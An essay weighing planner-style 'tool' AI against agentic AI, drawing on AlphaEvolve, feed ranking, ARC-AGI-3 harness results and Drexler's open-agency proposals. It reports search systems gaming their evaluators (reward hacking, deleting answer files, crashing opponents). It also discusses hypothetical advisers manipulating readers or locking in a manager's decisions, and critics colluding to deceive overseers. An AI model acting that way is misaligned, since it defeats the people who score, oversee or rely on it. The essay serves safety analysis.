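AlphaEvolve selects very strongly. In the mode that Georgiev and colleagues used most, the language model writes programs that search for a good construction, each with a time limit of, say, 100 seconds. One program can try millions of candidates. If a thousand programs each try a million different candidates, they cover a billion in total, and picking the best of a billion is about 30 bits of selection. That is three times as much selection as in the factory example, but the danger is much smaller.

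Even here the evaluators had holes. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system returned solutions that exploited the set-up of a problem without solving it. One cause was code that checked a condition at a limited number of points when it had to hold everywhere. As a simple illustration, suppose a function must never be negative, and the evaluator tests it only at whole numbers. The function

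cos(2πx) − 0.9

passes, because it equals 0.1 at every whole number. Halfway between them it is −1.9. Another cause was evaluators that relied on answers from cheap language models. The system was also sometimes drawn to trivial solutions, and Georgiev and colleagues found that designing an evaluator to avoid them was essential for new results.

Google now warns customers about these problems. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, part of its guide to AlphaEvolve, covers scores of the form

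objective = score − w × penalty,

where the penalty is for breaking a rule and w sets its weight. If breaking the rule adds 50 points to the score and the weighted penalty is only 20, the loop will favour breaking it. A factory planner scored on profit would treat a small fine for polluting the river in the same way. The guide recommends a much larger weight and, if that fails, an instruction that solutions which break the rule are invalid whatever they score.

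Other mathematicians have had similar success. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) lists results from AlphaEvolve and its predecessor FunSearch, which improved a record in combinatorics and found better rules for packing items into bins. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) used AlphaEvolve on three more problems. It stresses that mathematicians still have to design scores that reflect the mathematics they care about, and then prove that a pattern in the tested cases holds in general.

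This is good evidence that a strong search can be useful and safe when the evaluator is exact. It is weaker evidence about the hardest tasks, which are the focus of the argument against tool AI. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve was best at finding constructions that were within reach of current mathematics but would have taken people a long time to find. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

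### Ranking posts by engagement

A social media feed runs a propose-and-select loop whenever someone opens the app. The candidates are posts, usually scored by predicted *engagement*, such as clicks, shares and likes. No one reviews the selected posts before users see them. A ranking system is closer to an agent than AlphaEvolve is, because it chooses posts for their expected effect on a person, but it does not plan beyond filling the feed.

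*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's ranked feed with one that put the newest posts first. Pandey and Milli, in a summary with the same title, describe the study as a randomized controlled experiment, and the researchers registered their plans before they began. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), which reanalysed the data, explains that the researchers recruited users from an online panel and collected both feeds for each user at the same time. So differences in the news or in whom people followed couldn't explain the results. The ranked feed contained more emotionally charged posts and more hostility towards political opponents, and users said this content made them feel worse about those opponents.

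This problem didn't show up in the engagement score, because posts that made people angry could still get plenty of clicks. The researchers found it by looking at a feed without the ranking and asking people how the posts affected them.

Whether the score defeated its purpose depends on whose purpose we mean. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) describes an experiment that made users' feeds less toxic. People spent about 9% less time a day on Facebook, and saw and clicked on fewer ads. Combined engagement across Facebook, Twitter and YouTube changed only slightly, by 0.054 standard deviations. Still, an engagement score seems to serve a company that sells ads fairly well, and much of the harm falls on users. The empty list and the fake kernels, by contrast, were no use to anybody.

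404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes a more recent case of this pattern. It covers research which found that the ranking on X, formerly Twitter, put engagement above everything else. Some evidence suggests that a different score would help. Northwestern University (2026) reported on a trial that compared an engagement ranking, a newest-first feed and a "diversified" ranking, which gave less weight to toxic posts and to people who post extremely often, and more weight to posts likely to lead to constructive discussion. The researchers analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed users every week. The diversified feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform about as much as before. A company might still lose revenue by switching, because people may spend less time on a feed even if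 they enjoy it as much.

### What the candidates could reach

None of these loops returned anything that gathered money, influence or computers for later use. According to the plan version, searches on harder tasks will return things that do. Most of the candidates in these loops could not have done this. For example, a Kakeya set is a list of points, and a ranking system can only choose which posts to show and in what order.

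The nearest case, also collected by Lehman and colleagues, is from a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin. Students entered programs in a five-in-a-row tournament on an unlimited board. One entry was an evolved neural network that could play on squares extremely far from the centre. Many opposing programs responded by enlarging their copy of the board to include the new square, ran out of memory and crashed, which lost them the match. Evolution favoured this move because it won games. The network disabled its opponents without any concept of an opponent's computer, but it gained nothing it could use outside the tournament.

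Both this network and the GenProg candidate that deleted the answer files could affect things outside the problem they were supposed to solve. Engineers can often prevent that. Google's guide to AlphaEvolve advises users to reject any program that calls operating system functions, and to keep the scoring code in a separate file that the language model can't see. It also suggests running each program twice on the same input to check that the answers match, and testing the winning programs on data not used in the search.

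Some of these checks would also work for factory plans, but no one can close off the task itself in the same way, because a useful plan has to involve spending money, hiring people and dealing with officials. A search for one must therefore include actions that could also be used to take control, so AlphaEvolve's record is weak evidence that such a search would be safe. The failures of the evolved programs and the kernels are better evidence that such a search would exploit mistakes in its score, but they don't show whether the winning plans would involve seizing power.

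## Is a pipeline that proposes and selects plans already an agent?

Nobody would call the loop that evolved Feldt's braking software an agent. The factory pipeline is harder to classify. Its third system, which orders steel and reschedules deliveries, is an agent on almost any definition. But the planning side also does much of what an agent does, because the drafting model, the scoring model and the manager together generate options, compare their expected results and choose a plan.

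Whether the pipeline is already an agent depends on whether the models receive the results of their plans. If the company starts afresh for each plan, it sends one request, ranks 1,000 drafts and lets the manager pick, and the models receive nothing further. If it feeds results back, it puts reports from the building site and the accounts of finished factories into the prompt for the next drafts or into the models' training data.

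### Four tests for one pipeline

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or the like for ones that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. The definition depends on the system's internal procedure, so a bottle cap isn't an optimizer even though it keeps water in very reliably. Its designers searched for a design that worked, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything.

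By this test, the pipeline is an optimizer even when it makes plans from scratch, because it searches through drafts and its objective is the score that the scoring model gives each one. That score may not track projected profit as well as its label suggests, but the script still ranks drafts by it. Feeding results back can improve the drafts or the scores, but the pipeline is an optimizer either way. The test is easy to pass, though. A program that looks for the shortest delivery route also passes, and few people would call that an agent.

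Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) divides optimization into two kinds of process. A selection process can produce any candidate, evaluate it and discard it. A control process gets only one run through the world and has to steer as it goes, like a guided missile. Drafting plans from scratch is selection, because the company can reject 999 drafts at almost no cost, but it can't build 1,000 factories and demolish all but one. Once site reports during construction start changing the plan, the pipeline is controlling a single project, with a selection process inside it that may run again after every delay.

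The distinction also matters for counting bits of optimization. The drafts all exist, so we can calculate what share of them is as good as the winner. A construction project has only one history, so to count its bits we would have to compare that history with others that never happened.

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines an optimizing system without separating an agent from its surroundings. The system tends to move from a large set of starting states towards a much smaller set of target states, and continues to do so when disturbed along the way. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley qualifies. So does a crew building a house, because the house gets built even if a wall falls down during construction.

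If the company generates new plans over several rounds, the planning loop has this property only inside the computer. The next round would probably produce another draft that scores about as well if someone deleted the leading one. But if a flood hits the building site after the plan is issued, the loop does not respond. When results are fed back into the loop, it makes a new plan after the flood, and the factory eventually gets built.

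Flint's definition is useful for safety because it makes us ask which disturbances a system can overcome. A manager's decision to cancel the project is also a disturbance. If the pipeline works around her decision as it would the flood, and keeps trying to get the factory built, the company has a serious problem. A pipeline that recovers from floods but stops when she cancels is much less worrying, though both count as optimizing systems.

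Of the four, only the test in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) is meant to define agents. Roughly, an agent is a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. One of the paper's examples is a mouse that runs left or right for cheese on an icy floor. If the ice becomes slippery enough, the mouse may do better by setting off in the other direction, and a mouse that adapts to this is an agent.

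Suppose night shifts have always sped up construction, but a new law now closes any site that works at night. A pipeline that makes each new plan from old data goes on recommending night shifts, so it fails the test. But a good language model will probably drop night shifts if someone mentions the law in the request, so the verdict depends on whether the test includes telling the system about the change. If the pipeline gets feedback, nobody has to mention the law, because the closures show up in the site reports and plans with night shifts start to score badly.

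| Test | Plans made afresh | Results fed back |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues: search by an explicit score | Optimizer | Optimizer |
| Demski: selection or control | Selection | Control, with selection inside it |
| Flint: robust movement towards a target | Only inside the computer | Yes, for disturbances the reports reveal |
| Kenton and colleagues: would adapt if its effects changed | No, unless someone describes the change | Yes, an agent |

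I left the manager out of these verdicts because she is an agent herself, so any system that includes her contains one. If she reads about the new law and rewrites the request, then she and the models together pass Kenton's test even without automatic feedback. By that test, Drexler's open agency, in which people revise plans as reports come in, is an agent in the same sense as a construction firm. This is a weak objection to the scheme, since Drexler himself compares it to institutions. It matters more whether the rest of the system would adapt around the people in it.

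A planner could do that without any outside reports, by predicting how its readers will react. *Tools versus agents* imagines an AI that has to present a list of plans with descriptions. If it can tell that nobody would carry out a certain plan, it can give that plan any description, because no result will ever contradict it. It might then keep revising the list in response to the reactions it expects, until it reaches the only stable list, which has a single plan so seductive that readers feel compelled to choose it. The post presents this only as a possibility.

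As with Yudkowsky's patient, the danger arises only if the planner ranks its answers by how they affect the people who read them. Such a planner responds to the effects of its own output, so it passes Kenton's test for agency even though it only prints answers.

### A search that an engineer wrote

The factory pipeline can be an optimizer without containing a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for an optimizer produced by another optimizer, such as gradient descent. An engineer wrote its search as a few lines in a script, the company chose the score, and anyone with access can change the number of plans from 1,000 to 10. The drafting model is the product of a great deal of optimization, but that doesn't make it an optimizer, just as a bottle cap isn't an optimizer because people optimized its design.

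Suppose the company switches off the scoring model and orders a single draft. If the script did all the selecting, the 10 bits of selection disappear and the company gets an ordinary draft. But if the drafting model has learned to search for profitable plans on its own, the single draft is still strongly selected, by a standard that nobody wrote down and that may not be the company's.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that training is more likely to produce an internal search when the tasks are very varied, because a general method for finding answers can then take up less room in the model than a separate answer for each case. The model also needs enough computation at the time of use to run the search. But they suggest that building a search procedure into the system by hand may remove some of the pressure on the model to learn one. This is a point in favour of pipelines, because a model's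 search through its own drafts improves the results less when a separate scorer will select among them afterwards.

Feeding results back into training can undo this advantage. Suppose the company wants to stop paying for 1,000 drafts, so it trains the drafting model on past winners until a single draft scores as well as the best of 1,000 did. The model may have picked up shortcuts, such as always choosing a site near a port. Or it may have learned to compare several sites internally and keep the best. The company couldn't easily tell which from ordinary requests, since both would score well. A request for a factory in a landlocked country would be more informative, because the port shortcut wouldn't work there.

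Feedback through the prompt doesn't change the model's weights. The pipeline keeps what it has learned about earlier factories in a file that the company can read or delete. But the model may still contain a search. Many current language models go through reinforcement learning that rewards them for reasoning at length before they answer. In that reasoning they often consider several options and reject most of them, which looks a lot like a search produced by training. It is harder to say whether the model also has an explicit objective, as the definition requires, or only follows the one in the request.

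A component could also steer towards a goal without searching, as Demski pointed out in *Mesa-Search vs Mesa-Control* (2020). A trained model might have many learned reactions that reliably push events in one direction, much as a thermostat does with a single reaction. Hubinger's test would miss such a model, though Flint's or Kenton's might catch it. So a company that found no search inside its drafting model would have ruled out the danger from search but not the danger from this kind of steering.

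### One line of code

The assembly version claims that about one line of code separates a finished planner from an agent, like the "report" or "execute" line in Karnofsky's program. Yudkowsky pressed this claim on Ngo, but in his *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* he left room for a planning oracle to turn out to be the best design. He objected there to treating it as such an obvious answer that everyone should have discussed it.

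With a language model the extra code looks something like this:

```
history = [request]
while not finished(history):
    action = model(history)
    history += [action, carry_out(action)]
```

The model receives the history so far and returns the next action. The wrapper carries out that action and adds the result to the history. This wrapper takes four lines of code instead of one, but it provides the feedback that a planner lacks when it starts from scratch each time.

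In the comments on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, Ngo objected to the one-line claim with a point much like Soares's, that people have to think while carrying out a plan as well as while making it. He found it very misleading to picture a system that plans every step in advance, with agency needed only to execute the steps. The claim is true in the limit, presumably for a planner so good that nothing surprises it, but Ngo thought that reasoning from the limit makes people very confused about realistic situations.

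Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose the factory plan has 200 steps, each step works as written 99% of the time, and a single uncorrected failure ruins the project. A script that executes the steps blindly succeeds with probability

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%.

If whoever carries out the plan notices and repairs nine failures in ten, the chance of an uncorrected failure falls to 0.1% per step, and the project succeeds with probability

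0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 82%.

Replacing "report" with "execute" gets the company the 13%. The rest comes from thinking on the job.

The post's author replied that Ngo was criticizing something the story doesn't contain, because the model in it never writes out a complete plan. It produces one output at a time, on demand, and the author had tried to include only outputs it could plausibly have found from its observations. The author uses "optimization power" to mean this ability to produce good next outputs, and actions are one kind of output. On this view, being able to propose a good next action is still quite different from being an agent that takes it.

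I think this answers the objection, but it also weakens the slogan. If the model can already choose good next steps when something unexpected happens, four lines of code are enough to make it an agent, but most of the work went into training the model. A planner trained only to write complete plans might do badly in the same four lines. The size of the step from planner to agent therefore depends on the planner, and we can't judge it by the length of the code.

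Elsewhere in the comments, a reader objected that although the story's model has no memory between calls, it can pass information to its later calls by writing it into the text that they will read, and that a few pages would be enough to develop a plan. The author agreed that this was possible, but replied that almost none of the text a model learns from would encourage it, so it wasn't clear why a model would start. Developers have since trained models to do it. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company trains its models to write private reasoning before they reply or use a tool, and this reasoning stays in the conversation. If the conversation gets too long, a summary replaces it and the model continues.

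Another commenter joked about bored hackers announcing a program that lets people control their computer's terminal in plain English through GPT-3, a language model from 2020. The commenter was about half serious, and expected someone to build a tool that runs a model's code at the press of a button. The post's author replied that GPT-3 was not an existential risk, and didn't want readers to take away only "don't run code from neural networks". The commenter was right that people would connect language models to their computers. OpenAI's Codex, for example, writes and runs code and can operate a computer well enough to play video games.

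### The same model in two wrappers

A September 2026 measurement gives some idea of how much a wrapper can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player must explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan, so the games require the kind of thinking during execution that Ngo had in mind. Scores depend on how few actions a player needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports how one OpenAI model did in two wrappers, or *harnesses*, run by ARC Prize, the organization behind the test.

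In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model decides what to write in its notes, and the notes are what it carries forward through the game. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the other. Those two figures come from different settings for how much the model reasons, so the rows of this table are a fairer comparison:

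| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort the change of wrapper is worth about 36 percentage points, and at low effort about 80. In the Provider Adapter harness the effort setting hardly matters. At maximum effort there, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. (The baseline for each level is the median among people who completed it.)

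OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness then discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and, once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, also dropped the oldest messages. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in high scores for its models, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra also suggest this effect.

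Wrappers therefore affect capability, since nobody retrained Astra between the two columns. Still, the wrapper didn't supply the skill. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with much the same help, although on a different set of games. You could equally say the Standard harness holds Astra back, because it removes a memory that OpenAI's models have in training and in ordinary use.

The comparison also doesn't test the one-line claim directly, because both harnesses let the model act. It measures the effect of better memory on an agent and doesn't include Astra as a pure planner that prints its moves in advance and never sees the results. Ngo's objection suggests that a pure planner would do poorly, at least in games whose rules the player has to discover by playing.

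Changing two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score, which supports the assembly version's premise that a small addition can turn a mediocre actor into a much better one. The result also suggests that a company can substantially limit what a model can do by withholding memory from it, though the company would lose useful work as well.

None of this settles whether wrappers affect safety. The games contain nobody to mislead and nothing to steal, and ARC Prize describes them as closed-ended, with fixed mechanics and goals. A high score shows that Astra learned the rules quickly, but not whether keeping its reasoning would make it more or less likely to forge a permit when building a factory. A wrapper that makes a model better or worse at everything changes how much good it could do as well as how much harm. To make a system safer for a given amount of useful work, a wrapper has to reduce harm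 by a larger proportion than it reduces useful work, and a puzzle score doesn't measure that.

The harnesses also differ in how much of the model's reasoning people can inspect, which bears on safety. In the Standard harness, the model's memory is in notes that people can read, though Astra filled them with a compact shorthand that takes some effort to follow, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of moves. The harness with the far better scores carries forward reasoning that ARC Prize can't see. A company that wanted to check its planner's thinking along the way might have to choose between the harness it can inspect and the one that works best.

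ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, where it could run its own code in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and patrols, and another to check its predictions against what it saw. ARC Prize observed no evidence that Astra tried to break out of the sandbox, which is mildly reassuring, although it didn't need to break out to win.

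Even the tiger post accepts that the agent part makes a difference. The user in the story easily refused to run the paperclip script, but the post concedes that refusing would be harder if an intelligent agent were working to get it run, and that it is easier to abstain from optimizing the wrong things without an agent. The concession matters for the plan version, which holds that withholding execution adds little, because withholding execution gives a reader the chance to say no, at least when the reader can understand the plan.

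### Why companies may add the loop anyway

A company can only benefit from that chance if it is willing to pay for it, and Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that competition discourages this. An AI that only computes answers for people will be less efficient and less valuable than one that acts, because the person it advises is slow. Branwen also expects it to be less intelligent. An agent can choose what data to collect and which calculation to run next, and can learn from what happens, so the freedom to act makes it better even at a tool's work. It can sometimes make a question easier by changing the world, such as by controlling an unpredictable process before forecasting it. The ARC-AGI-3 results fit the efficiency claim fairly well, as the harness with better memory cost about a third less at maximum effort, though no person was slowing down either run.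 But the argument is about what people will build, and it gives no reason to think a planner without the loop is unsafe. If competition were the only problem with planners, a government could still use one for advice on how to deal with other people's agents.

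## What do defenders of decomposed systems reply?

Branwen's argument assumes that a system free to act does better work than one that only advises. Eric Drexler disputes this and most of the other premises of the case against divided systems. He wanted AI's abilities without a machine that improves itself, and he had taken a similar position on nanotechnology. Ngo (2019), who wrote *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* after several months of conversations with Drexler, points out that Drexler favoured manufacturing with atomic precision over tiny machines that copy themselves.

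Drexler's replies come from his 2019 report on AI services, his 2023 post on open agency, and *The Resource Frame*, which he revised in January 2026. The replies rely on different safeguards, each of which addresses only part of the argument.

### Race cars and buses

In the 2019 report, Drexler answers the worry about optimization power by arguing that strong optimization for a limited task takes abilities away from a system. A competitive race car, for example, can't carry a load of passengers. In the same way, an efficient translation program will never plan a car's route, because the extra machinery would use resources without improving the translations.

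This works through a cost in the score. Suppose developers compare possible drafting models by

score = quality of the work − c × computing used,

where c is a price that the developers set. Drexler notes that c needn't match the market price of computing, since developers can choose it to shape the system. An ability survives only if it adds more quality than its computing costs, so harder optimization removes useless abilities more thoroughly. Drexler also wants the score to charge for unintended effects on people, and the task to have limits in space, time and scope. He expects such a system to have less room for devising perverse plans, because devising them takes resources too.

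The searcher version of the argument holds that training for hard tasks produces general methods that also work for results nobody asked for. Drexler replies that training with the right penalties would remove any method the task doesn't need.

However, hard tasks may need those methods. A model that drafts factory plans has to predict how permit officials, suppliers and rival companies will behave. These abilities improve the plans, so the cost term doesn't remove them, and they are much of what someone would need to manipulate an official. The developers can raise c until the abilities disappear, but then the plans get worse.

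The cost term also applies to developers' choice of a system, whereas the plan version of the argument concerns how a finished system chooses plans. Even a small, efficient scoring model could give its highest score to a plan that poisons the river.

Large language models have made this safeguard harder to apply. Companies often use one general model for many jobs, changing only its instructions, so the model that drafts factory plans may also be able to write software and argue a legal case. Drexler's open agency scheme allows for such general models. *Role Architectures*, which applies the scheme to language models, limits how the model is used rather than the model's abilities. Each system gets a specific role, with separate tasks, designated inputs and a designated set of possible actions. Acceptable behaviour should be much easier to get in one such role than under all possible circumstances.

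### Advice scored as if people had already taken it

In Yudkowsky's example of the patient, the program chose its answer for its effect on the reader. Drexler proposes that developers avoid this by having an adviser rate each plan by what would happen if people followed it, regardless of how likely they are to do so.

Suppose a plan is worth V if the manager follows it and nothing otherwise, and she follows it with probability P. An adviser optimized for results tries to maximize P × V, while Drexler's adviser tries to maximize V alone.

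| What the manager reads | Value if followed (V) | Chance she follows it (P) | P × V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain account of plan A | 10 | 50% | 5.0 |
| Flattering account of plan A | 10 | 90% | 9.0 |
| Plain account of plan B | 6 | 95% | 5.7 |

The adviser optimized for results gains 4 points by making plan A sound better than it is. If it can't exaggerate, it recommends plan B, which is worse but which the client is more likely to accept. Drexler's adviser recommends plan A and gains nothing from exaggerating, because the expected value of an outcome, given that someone takes an action, doesn't depend on how likely they were to take it. Drexler would also have the adviser offer several options with different costs, benefits and risks, so that it doesn't need to know exactly how its client would weigh them.

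This answers the part of the plan version in which the wording of an answer manipulates its reader, but it doesn't make the plans themselves any better. Drexler agrees that avoiding perverse ways of meeting a request still depends on the quality of the options and of their assessment. A plan keeps its high value of V if it has a hidden fault that nobody has assessed correctly.

The method also covers only the decision it assumes. Suppose plan A is worth 10 if the company finishes the factory and nothing if the manager cancels halfway, which has a 30% chance of happening. If she approves the plan at the start, its expected value is 7. Adding contracts that make cancellation ruinous, and so cut that chance to 5%, raises the value to 9.5. So the adviser still has a good reason to constrain her later decisions, even though it has none to manipulate the first. Developers could score the plan as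 if she also chose to continue at every later stage. The contracts would then add nothing to the score, but neither would leaving her free to cancel.

### Curing cancer one job at a time

Wentworth's list of cancer plans assumes that something searches through plans for the whole job of curing cancer. In his 2019 report, Drexler doubted that anyone would set up such a search. Nate Soares had written that a superintelligent machine told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for its experiments. Drexler replied that biomedical research consists of very different jobs, such as developing laboratory techniques, modelling cells, dividing money among projects and treating patients. He found it hard to picture developers training one generic system on all of these as a single task.

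If separate systems do these jobs, most of the searches have harmless candidates. A search for molecules that bind to a certain protein can return only molecules, so it can't return a plan that involves kidnapping, though it could return a poison. Laws and institutional rules already require human oversight of experiments on living subjects and of treatment, so Drexler counts oversight as part of the job.

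This is probably his best answer to the plan version, because it removes the list of mostly hostile plans. It also allows strong optimization. Suppose ten jobs don't affect one another, and each system keeps the best of 1,000 options. The combined result is the best of 10³⁰ possible combinations, or about 100 bits of selection. Yet the systems have evaluated only 10,000 options in total, and none has ranked a complete plan.

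Some jobs consist of planning, though, and Drexler argues that AI can do these safely too. In his example, engineering design, one part of the system discusses with people what they want, and another turns their wishes into technical specifications. The core then repeatedly generates, simulates and scores designs. Those that pass a screening and compare well with the alternatives may be built. Drexler admits that a system which can model the world, make plans and talk to people matches the usual description of a dangerous oracle. He considers his version safe because no component has the task of improving itself or of maximizing a score over states of the world. Models trained to predict human approval would also help by discarding options with predictably bad effects.

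This system is still, at its core, a propose-and-select loop, so the plan still comes from a strong search. That seems acceptable for a bridge, where the candidates are arrangements of steel and a simulator can test most of what matters. For the factory, the candidates may include lobbying and lawsuits, and a simulator can't reliably predict their effects. The model of human approval doesn't solve the problem, because it is another proxy score. Gao and colleagues over-optimized a trained model of preferences in just this way.

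### Separate proposers, critics and executors

Drexler argues that each separation of roles in open agency removes something that a single agent could use against people. The models that propose plans receive their goals as prompts, so they have no permanent goal to defend against change. A single agent's plan might stay hidden inside it, but a proposing model has to output its plan in a form that other systems can act on. People may be able to read the plan too, and they can reject one that is poorly explained.

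*The Resource Frame* calls the arrangement a structured agency architecture. The architecture treats plans as mere information. It also limits the authority and resources of the systems that act, but not their intelligence. Drexler expects greater intelligence to help in every role. In the factory, the third system might have a monthly budget and permission to order steel, but not to hire lawyers or borrow money.

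These limits mainly address the assembly version. If someone runs a planner in a loop and gives it a login, the damage depends partly on what the login allows. The company can also monitor which services a system requests. Drexler's 2019 report gives the example of a system that organizes food production. It would be unremarkable for that system to use services for preparing and delivering food, but a request for help making neurotoxins to put in food might set off a warning.

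But limiting an executor's authority does more to stop it from departing from a plan than to stop a harmful plan. If the manager approves a plan that includes buying up the local water rights, the company will give the third system the money and permission to buy them. So the plan version still depends on whether the people and programs that judge plans can recognize harmful ones.

Drexler wants many different critics to help with this, but a familiar objection is that superintelligent critics would conspire with the proposers to deceive people. In 2019 Drexler answered that a conspiracy gets harder as the number of systems grows and as their histories, information and objectives diverge. It also gets harder when a single defector can expose the plot and when each decision is a one-off that most of the other systems can't observe. Developers have ordinary reasons to create these conditions,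 because they want competing proposals and independent criticism. They can also use fixed copies of a model that remember nothing from one problem to the next. Drexler adds that systems clever enough to infer one another's existence would also infer that some of them were adversarial judges, which would make deception look risky.

This is a good reply to the objection about conspiracy, but critics can make the same mistake without conspiring. Suppose each critic misses 20% of harmful plans. If five critics make their mistakes independently, all five miss a harmful plan with probability

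0.2⁵ = 0.032%.

Now suppose that the five critics are copies of one language model with different instructions, and that 10% of harmful plans contain a fault that this model never notices. If each copy independently misses one in nine of the other harmful plans, it still misses 20% overall. But all five miss a harmful plan with probability

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)⁵ ≈ 10%.

This is about 300 times as often as before, and adding a hundred more copies would hardly change the rate. Drexler's scheme therefore needs critics with different blind spots, and giving one model several roles may not produce them. Letting any critic veto a plan also means that more good plans are rejected. If five independent critics each wrongly object to 10% of good plans, together they reject 41%.

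### Who coordinates the parts?

Ngo expects AI services to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman system. He also thinks a superintelligence made of services would be much less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a unified agent. But he argues that services become harder to make safe as they become more powerful, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

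One reason is that many hard tasks don't divide neatly. Ngo gave the example of writing his own post, which required him to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas. That impression came from conversations and reading, drew on much else he knew, and changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the post.

Ngo allows that an advanced AI could have parts, but he doubts that it could compete if people had to specify, or even understand, what each part does. Systems that learn a whole task from start to finish had already outperformed systems whose stages people had designed. Drexler's scheme depends on each service doing a known task. Otherwise, as Ngo points out, we could call each lobe of the human brain a service, and the combination would be as dangerous as any other mind of its ability.

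He also expects merging services to be efficient. People use most of the same mental abilities for most of what they do, so if many services need similar abilities, one system might as well have them all. Language models partly support this, since one model can now do many jobs that would once have needed separate systems. Drexler can point to an opposing trend toward compound AI systems, which combine several models with search tools and ordinary programs. *The Resource Frame* cites work from Berkeley on these systems. Both trends can continue together, since the same general model can do several jobs inside a compound system.

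Ngo's other concern is the system that combines the services, which he calls an overseer. In the cancer example the ten jobs didn't affect one another, but a factory's site determines which permits it needs, which suppliers are close enough and which local officials have to agree. Something has to compare combinations of these choices. Ngo thinks the overseer would need a broad understanding of the world, superhuman planning ability and training on very long tasks, because it has to carry out complex plans and monitor them. If it also had goals, it could use every other service to pursue them, and dividing the work would have moved the dangerous search into the overseer.

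Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer out of limited services too, in which case their disagreement is about how well such an overseer would compete. The 2019 report supports this guess. In it, Drexler argues that managing a chemical company takes only a small part of what its chemists, accountants and engineers know. He also says that a single opaque system given a complicated task reproduces the task's structure internally, where people can't see it.

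In one of Drexler's examples, a translation network, a managing component sends each piece of a sentence to a few small "expert" networks out of thousands. We can't conclude much from this about planning a factory, because the manager only routes fragments of text. The experts also specialized on their own during training, in what Drexler calls peculiar aspects of language. That seems to support Ngo, who expects the most efficient divisions of work to be ones that people didn't design and may not understand.

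Nate Soares puts the objection more bluntly. He expects that either the separate services will lack what makes intelligence powerful, or one of them will contain enough general intelligence to recreate the whole problem. Drexler replied that his argument about collusion never assumed limits on intelligence, only that collusion is fragile under conditions that are natural to set up. This reply helps more if the danger comes from systems that deceive people together than if one service honestly searches for the best plan and returns a harmful one that nobody recognizes.

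David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, proposed a variant that relies less on human judgement in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He accepted that one stage of the process might contain something like a general intelligence, but its designs would have to meet formal specifications, and a program would check them against a formal model of the world. Like the check on AlphaEvolve's Kakeya sets, this check wouldn't depend on how the system found a design or how persuasively it described it. But a design could be proven to meet the specifications and still do harm through some process that the model leaves out. Dalrymple agreed that people would find it hard to build such a model without help, and thought that something more ambitious would be necessary in the long run. In March 2024 he added a note calling the draft largely outdated. Its replacement is *Safeguarded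 AI*, his programme thesis for ARIA, a British government research funder. He still considers the new proposal an open agency architecture.

### Is one workable design enough?

Drexler says in *The Resource Frame* that he needs only one workable design. He is right if his opponents argue that dangerous agency is unavoidable, because one counterexample refutes a universal claim.

Few of his critics need to claim that much, though. Ngo argues that unified agents will probably outcompete services and that people will build them, which could be true even if a safe design exists but nobody uses it.

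The burden can also fall the other way. If one dangerous system could cause a catastrophe that the rest of the world can't stop, a critic needs only one bad system, and the defender needs every developer to avoid building it. Suppose 20 companies are able to build very capable AI, and each has a 95% chance of keeping to the safe design. If their choices are independent, all 20 keep to it with probability

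0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

Drexler himself held that safety takes more than the existence of a safe design. In 2019 he saw no sharp boundary between safe services and unsafe agents, and thought people would probably build general-purpose agents unless someone actively prevented it. In 2023 he wrote that systems must collectively make catastrophically dangerous goals impossible to achieve. He didn't think this required a single dominant AI, but warned that it might take a degree of human coordination that is hard to get.

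His main hope is that powerful services will arrive before dangerous agents do. People could then use the services for advice and defence, and would have far more resources for surveillance and planning than any single agent could have. Ngo doubts that we should rely on global coordination to stop people building such agents, and he expects the agents to overtake the services eventually because they will have a more efficient internal structure. He therefore thinks technical research should focus on agents. He points out that cutting a 50% risk by a tenth prevents more harm than cutting a 5% risk by nine-tenths (5 percentage points against 4.5).

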